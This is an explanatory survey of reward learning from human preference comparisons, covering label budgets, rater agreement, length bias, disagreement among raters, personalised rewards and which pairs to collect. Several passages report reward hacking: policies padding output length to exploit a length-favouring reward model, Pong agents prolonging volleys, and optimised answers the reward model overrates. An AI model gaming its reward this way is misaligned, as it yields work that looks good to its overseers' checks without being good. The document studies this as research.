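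To save time, their own annotators checked only the errors that a language model had flagged. This took about 20 minutes per run for customer service and 30 for data analysis, but it leaves out any error the model missed. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts compared pairs of plans and code for testing agents. Each pair took 68 minutes but yielded five answers, one for each aspect of quality.

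People can nonetheless agree better about a long agent run than about two short summaries. Whether an agent did what it was told is a more definite question than which of two flawed summaries is better. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students reviewed recordings of agents operating phones, and pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. If their disagreements were random errors, reward learning would need 1.3 times as many labels from them as from perfect raters, compared with 2.3 times for the Reddit labelers. In *ScopeBench* (2026), five people judged whether agents had stayed within set limits. They were unanimous on 68 of 100 runs, so pairs of them agreed 81% to 87% of the time on average.

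In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts recorded whether a web agent succeeded, and also whether it caused side effects or got stuck repeating itself. A reward model trained only on success isn't trained to give a lower score to an agent that books the right flight but cancels another one in the process.

Judging single steps appears to be harder than judging the whole run, at least for the language models that developers use to save human time. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a model that judged whole phone runs agreed with people 89% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.77, while a more lenient judge that went step by step scored between 0.51 and 0.61. The best judge that Pisupati and colleagues tested agreed with people about where an error lay 88% of the time, and about what was wrong 65% of the time. A judge in *TimeWarp* (2026) reached 98.5% agreement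 on 200 web runs, but it had the reference answer. The labels that models provide for long runs are therefore mostly verdicts on the outcome, and the reward model has to work out which steps contributed to it.

### Length mistaken for quality

A reward model can also learn to favour length. Stiennon's group had labelers improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version above the original 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

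A reward model can easily learn to score length instead of quality, because longer summaries cover more and are often better, and length is much easier to detect than coverage. Suppose the longer summary wins 70% of comparisons. A reward model that measured only length would predict 70% of the judgments correctly, and in a budget of 5,000 labels, only 1,500 would count against it. Training a policy against such a model rewards padding, and the longer outputs slow down the next round of judgments.

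Part of the apparent gain from human feedback can come from longer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues limited their summaries to 48 tokens partly for this reason, but the trained policies still wrote towards the upper end of that range. After correcting for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 65% of the time, about 5 points less than before the correction. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's lead over one that had only imitated human summaries.

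Wu and colleagues controlled for length by telling raters to choose the summary that made better use of its length, so a good summary of 100 tokens could beat a mediocre one of 200. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality. These labels contain no information about how long people want a summary to be, so the researchers had to set the limits themselves, at 128 tokens for a summary of a passage and up to 384 for a summary of a book.

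## Tasks on which people disagree

People want different amounts of detail, so a vote among raters might not have settled how long Wu's book summaries should be. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's users prefer brief answers, 40% prefer full ones, and all of them report their preferences correctly. Two users picked at random then agree 52% of the time. The formula that converts agreement into rater error gives an error rate of 40%, even though nobody has made a mistake. An error rate that high would require 25 times as many labels as perfect raters would need.

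More labels measure the split more precisely. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the rule of thumb that it takes about 2.63/δ² judgments to show reliably that opinion is not evenly divided, where δ is the distance from 50%. That comes to 263 judgments for a 60/40 split and 26,300 for 51/49. With 10,000 judgments, the estimate of a 60% share is accurate to about one percentage point.

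None of this helps the 40% who prefer full answers. A perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model turns the split into a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of brief answers. A policy that starts out writing both kinds equally often and is trained to the optimum with a β of 0.05 ends up writing brief answers about 3,300 times as often as full ones. Keeping a 60/40 mix would be worse overall, since only 52% of answers would suit the person who asked, compared with 60% if every answer is brief. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a 51/49 split. To suit everybody, the reward must depend on who is asking.

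If raters disagree because of random errors, averaging their votes brings the label closer to what each of them would choose on a careful look, but if their tastes differ, averaging finds the larger group's choice. A dataset with one anonymous vote per pair can't show which case applies, because a 60/40 result could come from two groups with firm preferences or from raters who all waver. To find out, a project has to ask the same person the same question twice, or check whether knowing who the rater is helps predict the answer.

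### What pooled comparisons recover

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of outputs, ranks the outputs by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

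The Borda count can rank another answer above the one most people prefer. If the example also had a third, very long answer, the 60% might rank the answers brief, full, very long, and the 40% might rank them full, very long, brief. The full answer would then have the highest Borda count, although 60% prefer the brief one.

| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against full | Wins against very long | Average |
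|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Very long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The full answer now gets the highest reward, although 60% of people still prefer the brief one and nobody likes the very long one best. The result therefore depends on which outputs the project happened to include. The 60% could also make the brief answer win again by falsely claiming to prefer the very long answer to the full one. Changing the voting rule would not remove every problem of this kind. Lambert cites Arrow's 1950 theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a few basic standards of fairness at once.

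Pooled comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan's group imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that reading about the grant takes one unit of benefit from each of the 80% who don't need it and gives ten units to each of the other 20%. Mentioning it then yields 1.2 units per student on average, but loses 80% of comparisons. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Asking for scores would avoid this if one person's 80 out of 100 meant the same as another's, which is doubtful.

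### How much of the disagreement is taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chat answers. In MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, raters favoured different answers in 39% of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five, they disagreed in 24% of 12,000 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody felt strongly. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who found it clearly better.

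The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted likely reasons, often more than one per pair.

| Likely reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer is | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request could mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
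| Mistakes or made-up facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that matters of taste or unclear requests contributed to over 75% of disagreements. They based this on their own reading of the pairs, without asking the raters. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so some raters might have chosen differently on another day.

Ordinary reward models barely reflect such disputes. The researchers trained some on the majority's choice and others on every rater's vote, and both kinds predicted about as strong a preference for disputed pairs as for agreed ones. A Bradley–Terry model should in principle predict 60% for a 60/40 split, but these models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones no better than chance. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each answer did somewhat better.

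*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the main source on disagreement about values. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, so PRISM probably contains more disagreement than everyday use would. Even the most popular model among Americans was a person's favourite at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Some of this disagreement must be due to chance, since two good answers of up to 50 words can be hard to tell apart.

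Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test how many people should choose a model on everyone's behalf. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited the whole population. Smaller groups were more likely to make a poor choice. However, even groups of 100, when made up only of white Americans, chose models that did well with the US population on average but worse with non-white participants.

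A larger study suggests that many preferences are missing from the data. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between answers written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country. The answers that 21 language models gave in English matched only 41% of people's positions. Each participant's position on a scale was based on only about seven choices, so some of the spread would have appeared even if everyone had chosen at random.

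Models usually write the answers that people compare, so their uniformity limits what the judgments can reveal. Someone who has lost a relative may want a reply that speaks of faith. If all four candidate replies are secular, votes can't reveal that preference, however many are collected. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included a traditional one about 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Policies trained on the ordinary sets barely moved towards a chosen value, whereas those trained on the varied sets beat the original model around 70% to 90% of the time. A language model did both the labelling and the judging in that test.

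The same team used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM.

### Creative writing and images

People's tastes can differ on creative work. Lambert's examples include two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, and no fact settles which is better. However, aesthetic taste played a part in only about 5% of all pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, because most requests to chatbots aren't for creative work. Disputes over length were more common.

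The best-known figure for training on creative text is still the 5,000 judgments per style that Ziegler's group used. Their raters were told what to look for, such as vivid description. If they had been asked which continuation they liked, raters who prefer plain prose would have chosen the less descriptive ones, and the model would have learned an average of the two tastes from the 5,000 judgments.

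For images, Lee gives the number of votes needed to compare systems, not to train a reward. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, 14.2% of comparisons split 60/40 or closer, so each of those would need at least 263 votes to settle. The share was 41% for code, so subjective tasks do not necessarily produce more close comparisons. Smaller improvements take far more votes to confirm. A developer whose new image generator wins 55% of the time needs about 1,050 votes to show it, a fifth of the number of judgments Ziegler's group used to train a model to write in a particular style.

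### One reward per group

The simplest way to serve both groups is to train a reward model for each, which takes 10,000 judgments if each model needs 5,000. A project that recruits raters at random would have to collect 12,500 judgments to get 5,000 from the 40%, and 100,000 to get 5,000 from a group of 5%. Recruiting directly from the smaller group avoids these extra judgments, if the project knows whom to look for. Projects can easily recruit people from a particular country, but people who prefer full answers are harder to identify in advance.

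*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains country-specific reward models on PRISM judgments from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. It checks each model by comparing the model's rewards for possible answers to survey questions with how people in that country answered.

Survey answers can also replace direct comparisons. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries to a long-running survey of values, and had language models turn them into about 500,000 comparisons. The 250 comparisons per person all came from one interview covering 41 groups of questions, so the number of independent human judgments is far smaller. Training on one country's comparisons reduced the distance between a model's answers and that country's cultural profile by up to 27.7% relative to strong alternatives,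 though a model tuned this way still gives the country's minorities the majority's answer. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the trained models' answers more typical of their country. The researchers chose test questions on which the models differed most, and asked evaluators which answers were typical rather than which they preferred.

Even for a single shared reward, disagreement changes how a project should spend its budget. Barreto's group bound how far a reward model's error on the collected judgments can differ from its error across the whole population. With m raters who each give n answers, the main part of the bound is proportional to

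$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where W measures how much the error varies from answer to answer for the same person, and B how much its average varies between people. More answers per rater shrink only the first term. If B is a tenth of W, 10,000 answers from 100 people give the same bound as 1,000 answers from 1,000 people. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is therefore lowest when each comes from a different person, though training and paying thousands of raters for one answer each would rarely be practical.

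### A personal reward from a few answers

Five thousand judgments per person is out of the question. The alternative is to learn from many people which qualities tastes vary on, and then ask a new person only where they stand. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write person i's reward as

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x, y)$$

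Each φ is a score that everyone shares, such as one for length or formality, and each λ is the weight this person puts on it. Someone who likes brief answers gets a negative weight on length. The method has four steps:

1. Many people judge the same pairs of answers, and the dataset records who chose what.
2. A network learns the J scores while the program fits J weights for every person, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Starting the fit from the main patterns in the table of people and pairs keeps it stable.
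3. The scores stay fixed. A new person compares a few pairs, and the program fits only that person's weights.
4. The chatbot produces answers that score well under those weights, for example by best-of-n, without retraining.

On PRISM, about six shared scores were enough. The bounds for simple rewards suggest that fitting 6 weights should take roughly 1/200 as many answers as fitting all 1,280 features of Ziegler's GPT-2. The people who supplied the shared scores have to answer many more questions, but the small budgets usually quoted for personalisation don't include those answers.

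In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use similar correlations between people's tastes to infer preferences they never asked about. For instance, someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too.

Most tests of these methods use simulated people. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), also in the table, splits each person's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part.

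| Test | Answers per new person | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld, invented tastes | 5, 10 or 20 | Language models playing 84 users | Beats the unpersonalised model 77%, 83% or 85% of the time |
| Shenfeld, PRISM | 5 or 10 | Language models playing PRISM participants | Beats it 77% or 80% of the time |
| Shenfeld, volunteers | 15 | 28 people | Beats GPT-4o's usual answers 67% of the time |
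| Eldagla, Community Alignment | 5, 10, 25 or 50 | 60 people | Never predicts choices better than the shared reward |

The results with real people conflict. In the volunteer study, people preferred the adapted answers to GPT-4o's usual ones, with a margin of error from 57% to 77%. But that was the only comparison, and some of the changes may have pleased everybody. Showing each volunteer answers adapted to someone else would rule that out.

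Eldagla and colleagues made that kind of check on 60 invented users with opposing tastes, and a reward fitted to the right user predicted far more choices than one fitted to another user. On the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, it made practically no difference whose reward they used. Removing the personal part changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 points, and personalising did not help even people with more than 250 comparisons each. With only five answers from a new person, personalising lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because the program was fitting noise. Judgments from these varied raters did improve the shared reward, which predicted new people's choices 2.9 points more accurately than the reward model the researchers started from.

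People may still have stable tastes that the researchers couldn't detect, because they described the answers with one fixed reward model, which could miss some tastes. They did recover an artificial preference that they had planted in the PRISM data, so they would probably have found a strong, simple taste. The volunteers in Shenfeld's study may have had more to react to, since the shared scores there came from answers that deliberately differed in traits such as length and formality.

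Eldagla's group also found an error in the code for *LoRe* (2025), an earlier method that likewise sets a new user's weights from a few answers. The program stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones with stray brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. Correcting the error cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the ordinary reward model.

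Simulated users may make personalisation look easier than it is. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two language models judging for invented students chose the same answer 81% of the time, while the paper's two human authors agreed on only 70% of the comparisons they both labelled. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated only at about 0.3 with people's ratings, and that strong language models did about as well. Larger models may not solve this, since *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that a reward model's size has little to do with how well it predicts individual preferences.

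### The case against personal rewards

A personal reward trains a system to give people what they choose, which may not be good for them or for others. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to what counts as "legitimate" feedback. Some of their participants wanted chatbots that act like humans, despite evidence that this can cause harm. Others wanted a chatbot that argues their side in a political debate, where some people would want neutrality. The method can learn such preferences from fifteen comparisons as easily as it learns a preference for short answers, and it does not distinguish between them.

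One reply to critics of personalisation is that a shared reward also favours one side, usually the majority, and nobody is told. Kirk's group recommend making disagreements visible before deciding how to combine them. The reply addresses the complaint that personalisation is uniquely biased, but not the worry about harm, since a harmful wish does less damage when the majority outvotes it.

Developers can also limit what a person's answers can change. In the four-step method, a new person can only reweight the shared scores, so a developer could let the weights for length and tone vary while fixing those for safety. *LoRe* forbids negative weights, which prevents anyone from reversing a shared score. But if the only score for length favours full answers, this restriction also prevents the model from serving people who like brief ones.

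A third approach treats disagreement as a reason for caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of judgments about helpfulness and about harm, without recording which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another model predicted a range of rewards for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of that range. It preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. On matters of taste, the same rule would steer a chatbot away from answers that a minority strongly dislikes, even if another minority badly wants them.

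## Choosing which comparisons to ask for, and when

A project with a fixed budget still has to decide which outputs its raters see and when. In offline collection, raters judge only the starting policy's outputs and finish before reinforcement learning begins. In online collection, they judge the current policy's outputs as training proceeds, and the project repeatedly refits the reward model to their judgments. In the published experiments, online collection has helped more reliably than clever selection of individual pairs.

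### Why old judgments lose value

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like the ones raters compared, and training moves the policy away from those. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write cheerfully, they let the policy reach a KL divergence of 10 from its starting point. A typical continuation from the trained policy was therefore about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as it was under the starting model, so judgments of the starting model's text covered little of what the trained model wrote.

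Christiano and colleagues tested offline collection by having a simulated rater answer every question at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. A beginner at Pong misses nearly every ball, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and hardly any won ones. More clips from the same stage would have had the same imbalance. Comparisons collected later could have paired the long volleys with clips in which the player scores.

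Ziegler's group compared online and offline collection with human raters, using the same number of labels for both.

| Task | Labels | How often people preferred the online model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its results table.) The offline model's Reddit summaries were also often inaccurate. But each row compares only one pair of models, and the group warn that training runs vary considerably.

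Old judgments can remain useful even after a policy has moved a long way from its start, as the cheerful policy had. GPT-2 could already recognise cheerful text, and a reward model that favours mildly cheerful text will probably favour very cheerful text too. But a summarizer can develop faults during training that no early comparison contained, such as a new way of mixing up names.

Both groups collected labels faster early in training than later. After an initial batch, Ziegler's group collected three quarters of its remaining labels in the first half of training. Christiano's group halved the rate at which it asked for comparisons each time the total amount of practice doubled. The reward model needs many labels before it is useful, and later labels mostly correct it for changes in the policy.

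Online collection also made the work harder. Ziegler's group refitted the reward model 19 times per run and paused training whenever the raters fell behind, so a bug in any part could stop everything. By the time they identified a careless rater, some of that rater's answers had already gone into the reward model. They partly blame these conditions for the fact that they failed to notice raters were rewarding copied sentences. As a compromise, they proposed working in batches, in which they would collect judgments, train the policy against a fixed reward model, and then collect judgments of the new policy's outputs. Stiennon's group worked in batches the following year.

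### Asking where reward models disagree

Active learning tries to pick the comparisons that will give the reward model the most information, since a predictable answer adds little. Christiano's group trained three reward models on different random samples of the same comparisons. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each model predict the winners, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

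Suppose the three models give these chances that clip A will win:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 94% | 95% | 96% | Under 0.001 |
| Close call | 49% | 50% | 51% | Under 0.001 |
| Disagreement | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.107 |

The answer to the close call is the hardest to predict, but it would do little to improve the models, because they all predict that people would split about evenly. In the last row, at least two of the models must be wrong, and the rater's answer helps show which.

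Christiano's group call this method crude, and in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. This may be because three models are too few and disagree most about odd clips that have little to do with the task. The researchers write that the program would ideally estimate the value of each answer before asking for it.

Choosing comparisons by how much an ensemble of language models disagreed about them did not help at first. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found it no better than choosing at random. Networks that start as copies of one pretrained model may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

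### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

A team at Google DeepMind has since reported a much larger gain. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two answers for each prompt. They compared four algorithms:

1. **Offline RLHF** collects all the choices on the starting model's answers, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy.
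2. **Periodic RLHF** works in rounds. After every 25,600 choices it retrains the reward model and the policy on everything collected so far, and the new policy writes the next answers.
3. **Online RLHF** adjusts the reward model and the policy slightly after every 64 choices.
4. **Information-directed exploration** adds to online RLHF an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, and uses it to choose which answers to compare.

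Online training had a known weakness: it improved the policy for a while and then ruined it. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number ε, the "affirmative nudge", to the signal that trains the policy:

$$\text{signal} = P(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$$

P is the reward model's estimate of the chance that answer Y beats answer Y′. The signal sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of Y, and each pair counts once in each order. If P is 0.8 and there is no nudge (ε = 0), training raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, both with strength 0.3. With an ε of 0.05, the strengths become 0.35 and 0.25. On balance, training then raises the probability of the policy's own answers, which may keep probability from shifting to text that no rater has seen. Stopping early or training more slowly also avoided the collapse, but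 with worse results.

In the third and fourth algorithms, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. Online RLHF selects a random pair for comparison. Information-directed exploration attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, each with a fixed random component that helps keep it different from the rest, and selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative, the predictions varied least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most on "positive" and "Neutral."

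The labels also affect training on prompts that nobody has judged. After each batch, the updated reward model ranks 16 answers to each of 64 such prompts, and the policy trains on the top two and bottom two for each.

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. At about a minute per chat comparison, that would save some 3,000 hours of rating. But a simulated rater made the choices in place of people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback estimated each answer's probability of winning, and the program picked the winner at random using those probabilities. Like people, the simulated rater was inconsistent on close pairs, but it also scored the finished policies, so a policy would get credit for learning the peculiarities of its scoring.

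The tenfold figure reflects every difference between the first algorithm and the fourth, including the fresh answers, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Periodic and online RLHF both pick pairs at random and still did much better than offline RLHF, so choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the saving.

The paper also projects a thousandfold gain at a million choices, which is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to the win rates of each algorithm,

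$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. They then extended the offline curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as they had used. The projected gain depends heavily on the ratio between the two values of b. A tenfold gain at 20,000 choices and a thousandfold gain at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230. The formula also lets the win rate approach 100%, which is impossible if the starting model already gives the best answer to some prompts.

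### Close pairs or lopsided ones

Other recent work gives conflicting advice about which pairs to prefer. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Suppose the reward gap for one pair, A's reward minus B's, lies between 1 and 5. The range is wide, but A wins anywhere in it. For a second pair, the gap lies between −0.2 and 0.3, so the range is narrower but either option could win. Their rule takes half the width of the range, subtracts the size of the estimated gap, and asks about the pair with the largest result. If the estimate is the midpoint of each range, the first pair scores −1 and the second 0.2, so the program asks about the second.

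In theory, the new rule can need far fewer labels. In one worked case, the reward has d parts, each of which needs its own comparisons. The gap is 1 for all but one part, where it is a small number ε. Always asking about the widest range takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while the new rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

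This counts labels until the program knows the winner of every pair, including near-ties. A policy loses little if the reward model gets a near-tie wrong, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs by their effect on the trained policy. For DPO with enough labels, they prove that the policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to

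$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\right)$$

where n is the number of labels. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared answers differ in each direction in which the model's parameters can change, and Σ† is its inverse where one exists. The matrix I measures how much an error in each direction would alter the policy's answers. A good set of pairs makes the product small by covering the directions in which errors do most damage. The true values depend on the policy the project is trying to find, so the method substitutes those of the starting policy.

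Both the best guarantee and the theoretical limit have this form, so under the paper's assumptions, choosing better pairs from a fixed pool of answers reduces the number of labels needed by a constant factor. Asghari and colleagues project a gain that keeps growing with the budget, which would have to come from something else, such as fresh answers from an improving policy.

Han and colleagues tried the method on film reviews, using a program that scored how positive each text was. GPT-2 wrote eight continuations for each of 175 prompts, and the program labelled one pair per prompt. At the same distance from the starting policy, training on pairs chosen by the formula gave more positive text than training on arbitrary pairs. On Anthropic's chat data, GPT-4.1 also judged the results better when the formula chose 80,400 of the 160,800 pairs than when half were chosen arbitrarily.

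In artificial tests, ordinary sampling drew pairs in proportion to the starting policy's preferences. This gave poor results when the policy strongly favoured a few answers and the rewards lay close together. More labels hardly helped, because the pairs kept comparing the same few answers.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead get good results from comparing answers that may differ greatly in quality. Thirty language models of different sizes answer each prompt, and a reward model with an uncertainty estimate picks two of the answers. A large language model then judges which is better. The resulting data matched or beat data from fixed selection rules with as little as a sixth of the annotations. Seeking large gaps in quality also worked better than seeking the greatest uncertainty.

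The two kinds of advice serve different purposes. A close pair helps locate the boundary between winning and losing, which is what Zhao and Jun want to know. A lopsided pair gives the policy a clear example of what to write and what to avoid, even when the winner is predictable. Human raters should also make fewer mistakes on lopsided pairs.

### Picking the best of many

Lopsided pairs can also come from asking a rater to pick the best of N answers and pairing the winner with a random loser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* works out what this does to the learned reward. Take one answer that beats 90% of the others and another that beats 60%. In a simplified version, where the rejected answer is a fresh random draw, the training data favour the first answer over the second by odds of about

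$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{N-1}$$

to one. That is 1.5 for N = 2 and about 440 for N = 16. With larger odds, the reward model can make bigger errors and still rank the two correctly. The drawback is that a mediocre answer almost never wins a group of sixteen, so the data contain little evidence about which of two mediocre answers is better.

The best N depends on the budget. On answers written by a Llama model, training on 2,048 examples with N = 16 produced a reward model as accurate as training on 8,192 with N = 2. On artificial data with 131,072 examples, training with N = 2 gave accuracy up to 10 percentage points higher than training with N = 8.

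A large reward model picked the winners in the Llama test, so the fourfold saving in examples isn't a saving in human work. At 15 pairwise comparisons for each group of 16, the 2,048 examples would take about 31,000 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed for N = 2. A larger N helps only if people can pick a winner from the whole group much faster than they can make those 15 comparisons.

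The mix of candidate answers also affects accuracy. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers to the pool improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. The important distinction in that dataset is between harmful and acceptable answers, and mediocre answers between the two widen the learned gap.

### Why random pairs are hard to beat

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of choosing which comparisons to label. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, and compared two ways of choosing pairs from the same prompts, with the same number of labels and the same training. One method chose pairs at random, while the other chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Reward models and language models supplied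 all the labels.

Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and with GPT-5-mini as judge it did worse than random pairs for one of the models. Each round of questions and training also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Active selection did make training more stable. When the smallest Gemma model trained on random pairs for harmlessness, some runs collapsed, and its scores on general tests fell by an average of 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. With active selection, the scores hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

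| Study | How the program chose pairs | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Disagreement among three reward models | Random pairs | Negative in some tasks |
| *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* | Disagreement among language models | Random pairs | None |
| Asghari and colleagues | Disagreement among 100 small networks | Offline training | Over tenfold, including the gain from online training |
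| Melikidze and colleagues | Large possible gap in quality | Several fixed rules, including random pairs | Up to sixfold |
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertain prompts, then large predicted gaps | Random pairs | None that was consistent |

The studies conflict partly because they used different baselines. Asghari's group compared their full method with offline training, while Oh's group used a random-choice baseline that had fresh answers from the current policy. Oh's group suggests that those answers are already informative, and that a pretrained model needs so little steering that almost any of them will work.

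The pools of answers also differ. Melikidze's answers came from 30 models, so a random pair could easily miss the most useful contrasts. Oh's came from a single policy and probably resembled one another more, so there was less to gain from choosing among them. Asghari's group also used a single policy, but they measured uncertainty with an ensemble and trained a separate reward model. They report that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive. Oh's group tested only one selection rule, without an ensemble, so their result doesn't rule out that a better rule would help.

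Random choice is much weaker when a judgment of one item reveals nothing about the others. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the ranking of 100 items with known scores. Their program chose pairs in which the winner was hard to predict, much as a chess tournament pairs players with similar results. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. A reward model built on a language model can apply what it learns from one answer to thousands of others, so random comparisons waste less.

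Whether active selection is worth the extra computation also depends on who judges the comparisons. A twentyfold slowdown isn't worthwhile when an AI judge supplies labels for almost nothing. With the lawyers whose comparisons cost about 16 dollars each, avoiding even a modest share of the labels could save more money than the extra computation costs, but none of these studies tested that with human experts.

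## Why small budgets fail

However well a project chooses its comparisons, its reward model will contain errors, and optimisation tends to favour answers that the model overrates. In one test by Gao and colleagues, a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small reward model scored the answers. Its top choice out of 10 answers was "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold reward model scored at 0.48. Its top choice out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34.

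Some of the damage comes from luck. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated random error. Picking the highest score then favours answers with lucky errors. If quality and error both follow bell curves, only part of the apparent gain is real:

$$\text{real share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the learned reward's errors vary as much as quality does, half of the gain in reward is a real gain in quality. For a simple reward with fixed features, collecting four times as many judgments cuts the variance of the errors to a quarter, which raises the real share to 80%.

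Luck of this kind makes true quality rise less than the score, but it doesn't make quality fall, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. True quality does fall when optimisation goes on too long, and Gao's group attribute this mainly to outputs unlike any that raters compared. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison, a reward model may give its highest score to an enormously long answer that no rater saw. Fewer judgments leave more of these unusual outputs unchecked.

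### How true quality rises and falls

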